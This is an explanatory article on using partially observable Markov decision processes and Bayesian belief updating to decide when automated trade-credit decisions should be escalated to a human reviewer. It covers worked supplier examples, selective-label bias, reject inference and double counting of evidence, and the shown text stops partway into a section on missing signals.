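# When an automated business decision should be escalated to a human: acting on beliefs about hidden risk

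## Deciding without seeing the true state: the basic model

A supplier that ships goods on credit lends its customer the price of the goods until the invoice is due. In many companies, software decides whether to release such an order without the most important information, which is whether the customer is financially sound or close to failure. Automated decisions about loans, insurance claims and invoices have the same problem. Companies usually deal with it by escalating some cases to a human reviewer, who approves or declines them. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model that helps to choose which cases to escalate. It describes repeated decisions in which the true state changes over time and can be observed only indirectly, through signals.

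In an invented example, a supplier receives an order from a customer who is either sound or distressed. Approving the order earns the supplier 2,000 if the customer is sound and loses 18,000 if the customer is distressed. Declining it earns 0, and a review costs 150. As in most trade credit, the margin on an order is small compared with the value of the goods lost if the customer doesn't pay. Here, the supplier needs the profit from nine good orders to cover the loss from one bad one.

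### The parts of the model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition model T, a payoff function R, a set of signals Ω (which they call "observations") and an observation model O.

The supplier is either "sound" or "distressed". This state determines the outcome but is hidden, because no field in the order system records it. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compares the situation to a frog on a foggy pond that must jump between lily pads while unsure which one it is on.

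The actions are approve, decline and escalate. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that provide information, since in general every action does both. Approving an order, for instance, also gives the supplier a new record of whether the customer pays. Declining it produces no invoice, so the supplier does not learn whether the customer would have paid.

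A signal is anything the system can observe that is more likely in one hidden state than in the other, such as a late payment or a credit bureau's alert. The observation model O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of signal o once action a has led to state s′. Sound customers also pay late when a clerk is on holiday or an invoice gets lost, and distressed ones sometimes pay promptly to keep their supplies coming. Monahan describes two extremes. If every signal is equally likely in both states, the signals carry no information. If each state produces a signal that the other never does, the supplier can tell which state it is in, and the model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, where the state is fully visible.

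The transition model T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a customer in state s is in state s′ one period later, after the supplier takes action a. Some sound customers become distressed and some distressed ones recover. The formula includes the action because cutting off credit may cause a struggling customer to fail.

The payoff function R(s, a) contains the figures above. Because the customer comes back, payoffs from later orders also count, each multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every period that passes. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this factor can also represent the chance that the process continues for another period, which for a supplier is the chance that the customer orders again.

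From these parts the system computes its belief: the probability of each hidden state, given all signals and actions so far. With two states one number is enough, and b will stand for the probability that the customer is distressed. Bayes' rule turns the old b, the latest action and the latest signal into the new b. The expected payoff from approving the order in hand is then

2,000 × (1 − b) − 18,000 × b.

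At b = 0.2 this comes to −2,000. The customer is four times as likely to be sound as not, so a system that acted on the most probable state would approve and lose 2,000 on average. The system therefore needs the probability, not just a best guess about the customer.

The last part of the model is the policy, the rule that assigns an action to every belief. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the controller into this policy and a state estimator, which keeps the belief up to date. For the supplier, the policy consists of cut-offs on b that follow from the payoffs.

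### Why the belief can replace the customer's file

If the supplier based its policy on the customer's full history, it would need a separate instruction for every possible history. Three actions and two possible signals a month (paid on time or paid late) give six combinations a month, so after a year there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible histories. In general, the size of such a policy grows exponentially with the length of the history, according to the section *Partially Observable Decision Processes* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*.

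The belief b avoids this explosion and loses nothing that matters for the decision. The customer's state next month depends on the current state and action. Next month's signal depends on next month's state and the action, and the payoff depends on the state and action. Past signals therefore help predict the future only by providing information about the present state, and b contains all of that information. Two customers with different files but the same b have the same odds of every future signal and payoff under any given plan, so the same action is best for both. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. This property also lets Monahan restate the POMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the belief, which the system can always observe.

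A cruder summary than the belief is usually not enough. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, prove that any running summary with the same predictive power must contain the belief, possibly in another encoding. The most recent signal alone clearly does not, as an example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows. A robot is in a row of four cells, of which only the third looks different from the rest. It is equally likely to start in any of the other three, and its moves succeed nine times in ten. It moves east twice and sees nothing special either time, yet the probability that it is in the last cell rises from 0.333 to 0.450 after the first move and to 0.736 after the second. Similarly, a run of slightly late payments can raise the estimated risk even though no single late payment means much.

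All this rests on assumptions that a real customer file can break. The list of states must be detailed enough. If a customer six months into distress is more likely to collapse than one that slipped last week, then "distressed" combines two conditions, and the company needs to know how long the trouble has lasted as well as b. The usual fix is to add a state. Signals must also depend only on the current state and the last action, and not on each other. If two credit bureaus report the same missed payment and the system treats the reports as separate signals, it updates b twice for one event. The starting belief and all the probabilities must also be right. Even if every assumption holds, the company should keep the file, because it will need the old records to re-estimate those probabilities.

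### Amount limits, one-off scores and carried beliefs

Many companies would handle the supplier's problem by escalating every order above a set amount. An order's amount measures how much the supplier can lose, but not how likely the loss is. If a failing customer places only small orders, none of them will be escalated. In the invented example, all orders have the same payoffs, so an amount limit would escalate all of them or none.

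Rules based on visible facts can be much more elaborate than this. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) models enterprise workflows with a state built from the current activity, a flag for invoice verification, a value band and whether a human or a system acted. A gate escalates cases when the data offer too little support, the next step is hard to predict or risk is elevated. But each state variable comes from the log, so two customers with matching entries get the same treatment even if one is about to fail.

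A cut-off on a one-off risk score goes further. The system estimates the probability of distress from the data available at the time of the order and compares it with a limit. This score is already a kind of belief, but it doesn't link one decision to the next. Last month's late payment or review affects today's score only if somebody has built it in as an input. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) uses an estimated default probability for each applicant and calls its inputs the "state" for simplicity, although it acknowledges that the lender's environment is partially observable.

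Credit researchers long ago noticed a problem with treating each order alone. *The Credit Granting Decision* compares a single-period analysis of granting credit with a multi-period one, in which the firm revises the probability of collection as it gains experience with the customer, and finds that the single-period analysis ignores important future benefits. *The Formulation of Credit Policy Models* also treats trade credit as a sequential decision. Later, *An Extension of the Bierman-Hausman Model for Credit Granting* removed the need to end the model when a customer fails to pay, and *On granting credit in a random environment* (1998) added economic conditions that vary at random. A POMDP follows this work in carrying a belief from order to order, but it also lets the customer's condition change between orders.

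There is little direct evidence from business decisions on how much carrying the belief forward helps in practice, and the two most relevant recent tests come from AI agents. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) contains 100 core tasks in which an agent's final action looks harmless or ambiguous on its own but violates a policy given the earlier steps. Suppressing the risk visible in single steps left most of this risk in place, except where the check explicitly reconstructed the state of the workflow. This is good evidence for remembering earlier steps but weaker evidence for tracking probabilities, because an auditor can recover a workflow's state from the record of its steps, whereas nobody can recover a customer's solvency that way.

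One of Chattopadhayay and Halder's tasks is closer to the supplier's problem. A language model must open one of two doors. The right door earns 10, the wrong one loses 100, and listening first costs 1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. These are nearly the supplier's proportions. GPT-4o, now a dated model, succeeded in 38 of 40 runs (95%) when it received the exact belief at each step. It succeeded in 32 (80%) when it received only the latest signal, and also in 32 when it kept track of its belief in its own words, because in both set-ups it opened a door without listening first. This gap should be treated with some caution, because the exact-belief version succeeded in only 21 of 25 runs (84%) when it was run again for a separate comparison. On a larger task with 64 hidden states, the three versions showed no clear difference in payoff.

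Simpler designs are therefore often enough. An amount limit is enough when the available signals carry almost no information about individual customers and orders differ mainly in size. A one-off score is enough when customers order only once, or when a customer's condition changes so fast that last month's signals are no longer useful. It is also enough when its inputs already cover the payment history well, because the score then approximates the belief. Updating a belief over time is worthwhile for customers who return often, whose condition persists, and whose signals are weak individually but informative together. This requires a transition model and an observation model, and both can be wrong.

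### Doubt about the customer and doubt about the model

A belief of 0.2 reflects uncertainty about one customer, but not about the probabilities used to calculate it. Monahan states explicitly that a POMDP takes every element of the decision process as known except the current state, and Kaelbling and colleagues start from "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves.

Suppose two credit managers read the same file. They agree on every late payment but disagree about how often sound customers pay late, so one manager's model puts b at 0.04 and the other's puts it at 0.12. Approving gains 1,200 on average if b is 0.04 but loses 400 if b is 0.12. Whichever model the company installs, the output is a single number that doesn't show the disagreement. More signals don't settle this disagreement the way they settle doubt about the customer. If the model overstates how strongly a late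 payment indicates risk, every late payment moves b too far, and a longer file can make b more extreme without making it more accurate.

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, separate aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness inside a model, from epistemic uncertainty, the lack of knowledge that further data could reduce. They classify partial observability as aleatoric. These labels can mislead here because further data, such as a call to the customer's bank, would also reduce doubt about the customer. "Doubt about the customer" and "doubt about the model" are safer terms. Doubt about the model is still a serious concern. Badings and colleagues report that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, and *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) makes the same point about POMDPs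 whose model is slightly wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

An escalation rule based only on b therefore sends reviewers the cases in which the customer looks doubtful, but a case in which the model is badly wrong may show b = 0.01 and go through without review. Chattopadhayay and Halder's software includes a diagnostic for the crudest modelling errors, though they do not call it a safeguard. When a signal arrives that has zero probability under the model, which cannot happen if the model is correct, the program logs the event for an operator to review and continues running. Most modelling errors only make some signals too likely or too rare under the model, so this diagnostic does not catch them.

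A company can include part of this doubt in its belief by treating the choice of model as another hidden state. This requires a list of candidate models, a starting probability for each, and more computation. Where the experts cannot agree on such probabilities, Bovy, Suilen and Probine (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, keep all the candidate models and look for the policy with the best worst case across them. If the supplier had to choose between approving and declining on this principle, it would decline the disputed order, because approving might lose 400. Declining costs it 1,200 if the optimistic manager is right, so a worst-case policy makes sense only if somebody seriously believes each candidate model.

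*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses the reverse problem. Given a policy and a minimum acceptable performance, it computes how far the observation model can be off before the policy is no longer guaranteed to meet that minimum. This is probably more useful for a supplier whose system is already running, because the credit department can compare the resulting margin of error with its own payment records.

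## Choosing the hidden states and signals, and estimating the probabilities

The model needs only a few of the distinctions a credit manager could draw between customers, such as whether they are growing, seasonal or dependent on one buyer. Two conditions belong in separate hidden states only if they call for different actions or evolve differently. Suppose a supplier has two customers who are short of cash, one because a large buyer paid late and the other because the business loses money every month. If the supplier would treat both the same way, and both recover or fail at the same rate, they can share a single state called "distressed". If the first usually recovers within a quarter and the second rarely does, a shared state will have a recovery rate that is wrong for both, and the supplier will keep declining orders from customers who are sound again.

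A customer's habit can distort b even if it affects only the signals. Some sound customers pay ten days late every month because they pay all their bills on a fixed date. This changes neither the best action nor the chance of failure. But if the model has only one "sound" state, each late payment counts as new evidence of distress, and b keeps rising even though the customer is sound. The company can add a state for sound but slow payers or, more simply, measure each delay against the customer's usual delay.

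Adding states requires more data because there are more probabilities to estimate. With n states, the transition model needs n × (n − 1) probabilities for each action, so two states need 2, four need 12 and eight need 56. Each state also needs its own probability for each signal. If a state is rare, there will be few records for estimating its probabilities.

### Distress and fraud

Financial distress and fraud are better modelled as separate hidden states than as a single "risky" state. A distressed customer means to pay but can't, while a fraudulent one never meant to pay. Both leave invoices unpaid, and both may place an unusually large order shortly before they stop paying, but they need different reviewers. A credit analyst can judge distress from accounts and bank statements, whereas a fraud investigator checks identities, delivery addresses and bank details. The two states also change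 differently over time, since distress develops over months and can pass, while a fake company remains fake.

If a customer can be sound or distressed and also honest or fraudulent, there are four combined states. A third yes-or-no condition makes eight, and ten conditions make 1,024, with over a million transition probabilities for each action. The slides for the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Edison*, a prototype that predicts what will hold up a sales order, define each state as an issue or a combination of issues, such as a delivery block together with a billing block. They list about a dozen kinds of issue. Twelve issues that could occur in any combination would give 4,096 states, but the slides' diagram has six.

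The supplier can shorten the list by merging combinations that lead to the same action. A fraudulent customer goes to the fraud investigator whether or not it is also short of money, so three states are enough: sound, distressed and fraudulent. Two separate two-state models would need even fewer probabilities, but they handle shared signals badly. For example, an unpaid invoice raises the probability of both distress and fraud. If a genuine bank statement then shows an empty account, distress explains the unpaid invoice and fraud becomes less likely. A separate fraud model would miss this change. The supplier in the invented example uses only two states, sound and distressed, and leaves fraud to a separate check.

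### The signals a company has

Most suppliers already have several signals of distress or can buy them. These signals typically have the following weaknesses, though the details vary by country and contract.

| Signal | Delay | Gaps | Who can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment delays | At least the payment term, often 30 days or more | Stop when the supplier stops selling on credit | The customer, by paying this supplier first and others late |
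| Disputes | Days or weeks after delivery | Many customers never raise one | The customer, by inventing a complaint to gain time; sales staff, by recording a late payment as a dispute |
| Credit bureau scores | Weeks or months | Little information on young and very small companies | The customer, through flattering accounts; other creditors' reports are harder to influence |
| Bank data | About a day with direct access, weeks with posted statements | Require consent and may cover only one of several accounts | The customer, by moving money before the statement date or forging the statement |
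| Documents such as annual accounts | Often many months | Missing or unaudited for many small companies | The customer or its accountant |

Credit models already use several of these signals. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds scorecards from 150,000 consumer records, using the number of earlier payments that were 30 to 59 days late as a sign of future default. *AI-BAAM* (2025) uses bank statements to score small Malaysian companies, some of which have little credit history.

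Missing information can be a signal. The 2026 scorecards put missing incomes in their own category instead of guessing a value. The supplier could likewise have a category for cases where it asked for a bank statement and did not receive one, which are probably more common among distressed customers. It should keep these separate from cases where it did not ask, which reflect its own procedures and give little information about the customer.

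Delays are easier to handle if the company estimates its probabilities from the values staff saw when they made each decision. A bureau score seen in June may describe the customer's condition in March, but if the records pair it with the customer's state in June, the estimated probabilities already allow for the delay. Manipulation is harder to correct for, because once customers learn which signals count, the old records no longer describe their behaviour.

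### Counting and hidden Markov models

If the customer's state comes to light later, the company can estimate the probabilities by counting. After an insolvency, for example, an analyst goes back through the file and marks the months in which the customer was already distressed. The estimates are then simple shares:

T(s, a, s′) is the fraction of months in state s with action a that led to state s′.

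The observation model gives, for each state and action, the share of months in which a given signal appeared. Failures are usually too few for precise estimates. If a small supplier has records of 500 sound customer-months and distress followed 5 of them, the estimated chance that a sound customer becomes distressed is 1% a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Labelling months as sound or distressed is also partly a matter of judgement, because nobody knows exactly when distress began, and a customer who defaults may be sound but withholding payment over a dispute.

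Often the state never comes to light. The company can then fit a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces signals. (Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes a POMDP as a Markov decision process combined with a hidden Markov model.) The standard method is expectation-maximisation, known in this setting as the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with guessed probabilities and repeats two steps:

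1. For every customer and month, it calculates the probability of each hidden state, and of each pair of states in successive months, given the customer's whole file. This includes later signals, which the system did not have at the time.
2. It counts as before, but with fractions. If a month with a late payment has a 30% probability of distress, it adds 0.3 of a late payment to the distressed count and 0.7 to the sound count. These counts give new transition and signal probabilities.

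The fit to the data never gets worse between rounds, and the algorithm stops when the fit no longer improves. As *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) explains, the result may be only a local maximum, so analysts run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best fit. For a POMDP, they must also count separately for each action.

The algorithm identifies the states only by number, so the company has to work out what each one represents. In a seasonal trade, the two states that fit best might be summer and winter rather than the presence or absence of distress. The company should therefore check whether customers known to have failed were in the supposed "distressed" state beforehand. If it already knows a customer's state in some months, it can also fix those values and have the algorithm estimate the rest.

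The financial work closest to this problem has used hidden Markov models more often for whole portfolios than for individual customers. *A hidden Markov approach to disability insurance* (2014) uses expectation-maximisation to fit one to claims from the Swedish insurer Folksam, with hidden risk factors that affect all policyholders. *Interacting Default Intensity with Hidden Markov Process* (2016) models credit default with the condition of the economy as the hidden state, and tests the model with numerical experiments. The supplier, however, needs a hidden state for each customer, and each customer provides only a few signals a month.

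### Orders the supplier declined

A supplier has no payment record for orders it declined, so it can learn only from the outcomes of orders it approved, a problem known as selective labels. The effect can be large. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied micro-loans in Spain from the lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower missed at least three months of payments, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way. Even among approved borrowers, those who only just qualified are riskier. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) puts their default rate 1 to 6 percentage points above the average for approved borrowers in the same group.

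How much harm this does depends on why the supplier declined the orders. In an invented batch of 1,000 past orders, 100 came from distressed customers. A disputed invoice preceded 40 of these 100 orders and 40 of the 900 from sound customers. The supplier approved every order without a dispute and half of the 80 with one, and it always learned the customer's state after approving an order. The table compares a clerk who declined every second disputed order with a manager who made phone inquiries and declined the 40 that sounded worst.

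| | All orders | Clerk | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed orders with a known state | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of these from distressed customers | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Share of known distressed orders with a dispute | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 8 of 68 (12%) |
| Same share, with approved disputed orders counted twice | – | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 76 (21%) |

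The clerk's refusals depended only on a recorded signal. Statisticians call the missing outcomes "missing at random", even though the refusals follow a rule. The records still give the right probability of distress after a dispute, 50%, so, as Kozodoi and colleagues note, a scorecard based on logistic regression needs no correction in this case. A POMDP needs a correction because its observation model contains the reverse probability, that of a dispute given distress, which is 25% in the records instead of 40%. Counting each approved disputed order twice, to account for the one declined, restores the correct figure.

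The manager used information that the system never recorded, so the outcomes are "missing not at random" and the same correction fails. In the corrected records, distressed customers appear about three times as likely as sound ones to have disputed an invoice, when they are actually nine times as likely. Warning signs of distress look more harmless in the data when the manager was better at catching distressed customers.

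Reweighting also requires enough approvals. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examined 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which had accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One accepted application had to represent 307 applications, and the weighted data held about as much information as 342 applications. Reweighting cannot recover outcomes for a group in which the lender approved nobody. The American online lender Lending Club funded no loans in 2014 to borrowers with credit scores below 662, but 66% of the applications it declined had scores below that.

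The company should keep declined customers in the data when it fits a hidden Markov model. Their older invoices and bureau scores still provide signals, and expectation-maximisation can use these to estimate the customers' states. But this too works only if the company based its refusals on signals it recorded.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The easiest remedy is to treat reviewers' verdicts as outcomes. If a reviewer declined an order because the customer seemed distressed, the company records the customer as distressed. This assumes that reviewers are usually right about the cases they see. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) cites a 1989 finding from American Express in Britain, where loan officers were right less than half the time about whether borderline applicants would default. The finding is old, but it concerns borderline cases, which are the ones a company escalates.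 A model fitted to such verdicts learns the reviewers' mistakes, so its later agreement with reviewers is little evidence that it is accurate.

Disagreement between reviewers can be more useful than their verdicts, because when cases are assigned at random, the business can observe the outcomes of cases that lenient reviewers approved but stricter ones would have declined. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods based on this idea and tests them on 10,459 approved home-loan applications, for which the researchers simulated the missing outcomes. The idea fails if the most experienced reviewer gets the hardest cases, as happens in many credit departments.

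A supplier that declined an order can still learn some outcomes later by checking whether the customer appears in an insolvency register. This check misses distressed customers who recover or close without a public record. Credit bureaus sell more detailed records, though *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns that buying them can be unrealistic for some lenders. When the budget is limited, cases can be prioritized using the method in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), which ranks hidden outcomes by how much each would narrow the possible range of a model's largest errors, per unit of cost. In tests on loans whose repayment was known but masked, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% when the cases were picked at random.

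Approving a small random sample of the orders the system would decline requires the weakest assumptions. The supplier must pick the orders purely at random and record each order's probability of being picked, and staff must then treat these customers like any others. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how badly past refusals had distorted a lender's model, "at near-zero cost".

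The invented supplier would lose money by approving a random sample of the orders it would otherwise decline. If those orders have an average b of 0.3, each approval loses 4,000 on average. With 1,000 refusals a year and a 3% sample, the supplier would lose about 120,000 a year to learn the outcomes of 30 orders, around nine of them from distressed customers. It could sample only small orders, but it would then have to assume that the customers who place them behave like the rest.

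Reject inference is the credit industry's name for estimating the missing outcomes from existing data. Kozodoi and colleagues used several such methods to train models and tested the models on Monedo's random sample. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates of 20–40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Main assumption | Bad loans |
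|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Past refusals do not distort the model | 23.9% |
| Label all of them bad | Every refusal was right | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cut-off on the old model's score | The old scores hold for rejected applicants | 24.6% |
| Parceling: label a chosen share of each score band bad | An analyst knows how much riskier they are | 24.0% |
| Heckman model: estimate acceptance and default together | The two are linked in a specific statistical form | 23.8% |
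| Reweight the accepted applicants | Refusals depended only on recorded data | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning: label only the clearest cases, then repeat | The most confident scores are right | 22.1% |

The best method is Kozodoi and colleagues' own, and the data come from one lender, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The gain over ignoring rejected applicants was less than two percentage points, and they describe the potential of reject inference as modest. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements.

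The main weakness is that nobody can test the crucial assumption with the lender's own data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that, when refusals depend on unrecorded information, the correction rests entirely on expert judgement. *AI-BAAM* gives an example of a circular check. It applied a model trained on approved companies to the rejected ones and found none in the low-risk group. It took this as a sign that the model could be extended to new applicants, even though the comparison included no repayment records for rejected companies.

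Bücker's study of the German bank shows why better statistics may not help. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, tried to correct for unrecorded information with a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts default but plays no part in the acceptance decision. The variable it used, months at the current address, had no visible effect on acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either, scoring 0.33 on a test where the usual minimum is 10. The data therefore barely constrained the correction. The estimated odds of acceptance were anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one.

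Bücker proves that if a lender chooses the best available predictor of default, any characteristic that improves the prediction also affects acceptance, so it cannot serve as a shadow variable. The supplier would therefore need a predictor of distress that did not affect its past decisions.

*Reject Inference and Sample Selection* limits these methods to consumer lending because corporate loans are too varied and too few. For a supplier offering trade credit, insolvency registers and a small random sample are therefore a better starting point than reject inference. The supplier can also calculate how much its estimates would change if declined customers were worse than approved ones by a stated factor, which Mansouri's method applies as a limit on the odds. In the manager's case above, 20% of the approved disputed orders came from distressed customers, so a factor of 2 would allow a share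 between 11% and 33% among the declined ones. The true share was 80%, which would require a factor of 16.

### Published models of business processes

The Hasso Plattner Institute's prototype covers the process from a customer's order to its invoice. It was designed to learn from millions of past sales orders which fields and conditions precede each issue. Decision trees, one for each state, use a new order's data to calculate a starting belief, for example 67% for one combination of issues and 13% for another. Each action, such as fixing missing data, changes the state with a certain probability, and the payoffs include delays, contractual penalties and lawyers' fees. According to the slides, this approach is better than simple rules such as dealing with the most severe issue first, but they support this with reasoning and report no trial on live orders. They also don't explain how to estimate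 the effects of actions, which can be learned from past orders only if staff tried different actions on similar ones.

*Using Markov Theory to Deliver Informed Decisions* (Guerreiro, 2018) combines POMDPs with enterprise engineering, which describes a company as a network of transactions between people with defined roles. Managers often cannot tell what state a process is in, so the model gives them a graph of the best action after each sequence of signals. The case study is an agro-food company. *Decision-making in partially known business process environments using Markov theory* (Guerreiro, 2021) also applies the approach to an agro-food company. It validates the approach by interpreting the model's results to check that they make sense, without testing it on live decisions. *Business Processes Compliance in Partially Observable Environments* (Silva, Sousa and Guerreiro) uses a simulation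 to study whether a company can keep its processes within the rules when it can only partly observe those processes.

Recent work on AI agents uses the same framework but mostly avoids estimating its probabilities. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's diagnosis of computer system failures as a POMDP, but replaces the hidden state with a short list of visible states because estimating beliefs requires too much computation and data. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a POMDP, but its system keeps a ledger of established facts and rules instead of probabilities. On a benchmark of simulated company workflows, the system's rate of safely completed tasks was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the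 strongest competing method of the same type. A ledger suits that benchmark because the agent can uncover a hidden rule by trying an action and checking the records, but it doesn't suit a customer's solvency, which the agent can't establish that way.

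## Updating the belief as signals arrive

Once the supplier has estimated its probabilities, it can update b every month with a short calculation called the Bayes filter. First, a prediction step adjusts last month's b for the chance that a customer has since become distressed or recovered. A correction step then raises b if the new signal is more common among distressed customers than among sound ones, and lowers b if it is less common among distressed customers.

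With T for the transition model and O for the observation model, as before, the two steps are:

predicted b(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s), summed over all states s

new b(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × predicted b(s′) ÷ N

N is the sum of O(s′, a, o) × predicted b(s′) over all states. Dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the invented example, the supplier starts with b at 3%. Each month, 2% of sound customers become distressed and 10% of distressed ones recover, whatever the supplier does. A payment is late with probability 0.10 if the customer is sound and 0.60 if it is distressed. Prediction gives

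0.90 × 3% + 0.02 × 97% = 4.64%.

Of 10,000 customers with a predicted belief of 4.64%, 464 are distressed and 9,536 are sound. About 278 of the distressed customers and 954 of the sound ones pay late, so 278 of the 1,232 late payers are distressed, or 22.6%. Among the 8,768 who pay on time, 186 are distressed, or 2.1%. The correction after one late payment therefore makes b about five times as high, but the customer is still probably sound.

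If the payment was late, b starts the next month at 22.6%. Prediction lowers it slightly to 21.9%, because at that level recoveries outweigh new cases of distress. A second late payment then raises b to 62.7%, while an on-time payment would lower it to 11.1%.

### Why the prediction step matters

Programmers can easily forget the prediction step, because the correction step alone looks like Bayes' rule. Chattopadhayay and Halder left it out of the first published version of their algorithm and restored it in 2026. Their experiments can't show how much harm the omission does, because the hidden state rarely changes in their simulated tasks. On the task with two doors, the filter without prediction succeeded in 23 of 25 runs and the full filter in 21.

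In the supplier example, leaving out the prediction step makes the filter slower to detect distress. Suppose a customer pays on time for a year. With both steps, b settles at about 1.5%, because the customer could always have become distressed in the past few weeks. Without prediction, every on-time payment lowers b further, to about two in a million after a year. If the customer then starts paying late every month, b rises above 50% at the second late payment with the full filter, but only at the eighth without prediction.

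Unlike expectation-maximisation, the filter can use only signals that have already arrived. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) therefore modifies an existing type of neural network that originally used later signals to infer the current state.

### Adding up the evidence

The correction becomes a simple addition when the belief is written as log-odds, ln(b ÷ (1 − b)):

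new log-odds = predicted log-odds + ln(probability of the signal if distressed ÷ probability of the signal if sound)

The fraction in the last term is the signal's likelihood ratio. A late payment has a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6, which adds 1.79 to the log-odds. An on-time payment has a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44, which subtracts 0.81. The predicted belief of 4.64% has log-odds of −3.02. A late payment raises the log-odds to −1.23, which is a belief of 22.6%.

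This form lets a credit manager see how much each signal contributed, for example that one late payment outweighs two on-time ones. It also helps with rounding. Computers can round a product of many small probabilities down to zero, and Chattopadhayay and Halder's program uses logarithms to prevent this. The system still has to convert the log-odds back to a probability at the start of each month, because the prediction step can't be done by addition.

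### Counting one fact twice

The most common updating error is counting the same fact twice. Suppose the ledger shows a late payment and, a few days later, a credit bureau reports it too. If the system treats the report as a new signal, it multiplies the odds by 6 twice, and b goes from 4.64% to 63.7% instead of 22.6%. One late payment then raises b slightly more than two late months in a row should.

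*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells an example of this mistake from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*: a man who doubts a newspaper story buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on the same news agency would give him more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two independent reports.

Business data often record the same event more than once. An invoice that is still unpaid in the second month may appear in the ledger as another late payment. A customer's bureau score may fall because the supplier itself reported the customer to the bureau. A simple precaution is to label each signal with an identifier for the underlying event, such as an invoice number, and to update b only once per event.

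Labels are not enough if two signals overlap only partly. The correct calculation multiplies the likelihood ratio of the first signal by the likelihood ratio of the second given the first. If the bureau only repeats the ledger, its report is equally likely in both states once the ledger entry is known, so its ratio is 1 and b stays at 22.6%. Suppose instead that the bureau reports a late payment to another supplier. Among customers who have just paid this supplier late, 80% of the distressed and 40% of the sound also paid another supplier late (invented figures). The report then has a ratio of 2, and b rises to 36.9%.

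Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such overlapping reports provide. In their simulated cases, two sources each make three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source range from independent to identical. The table shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source. The other columns give the error of three simple rules, measured as the average squared distance from the exact probability.

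| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports | Error if all count in full | Error if only the earliest counts | Error if the majority counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the earliest report from each source, a common way to remove duplicates, is worse than double counting when the overlap is small. Counting each source's majority report once works better than keeping the earliest at every level of overlap except complete duplication, where the two methods perform equally. A supplier that can't estimate the overlap could start with the majority rule, although the exact errors depend on how the simulation was set up.

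Double counting can also happen after escalation. If b already includes a late payment and the reviewer raises the estimate again after seeing it in the file, the payment counts twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "correlation neglect" and models a person who treats their own information and the AI's as independent. Overlap between the two makes the AI's advice less valuable, and double counting adds a further loss. The supplier can reduce the problem by showing reviewers which signals b already includes.

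### Missing and stale signals

If no invoice was due this month, the system has no new signal with which to correct the belief, so it runs only the prediction step. Arcieri and colleagues separate prediction from correction so that the prediction step can carry the belief forward when no signal arrives.

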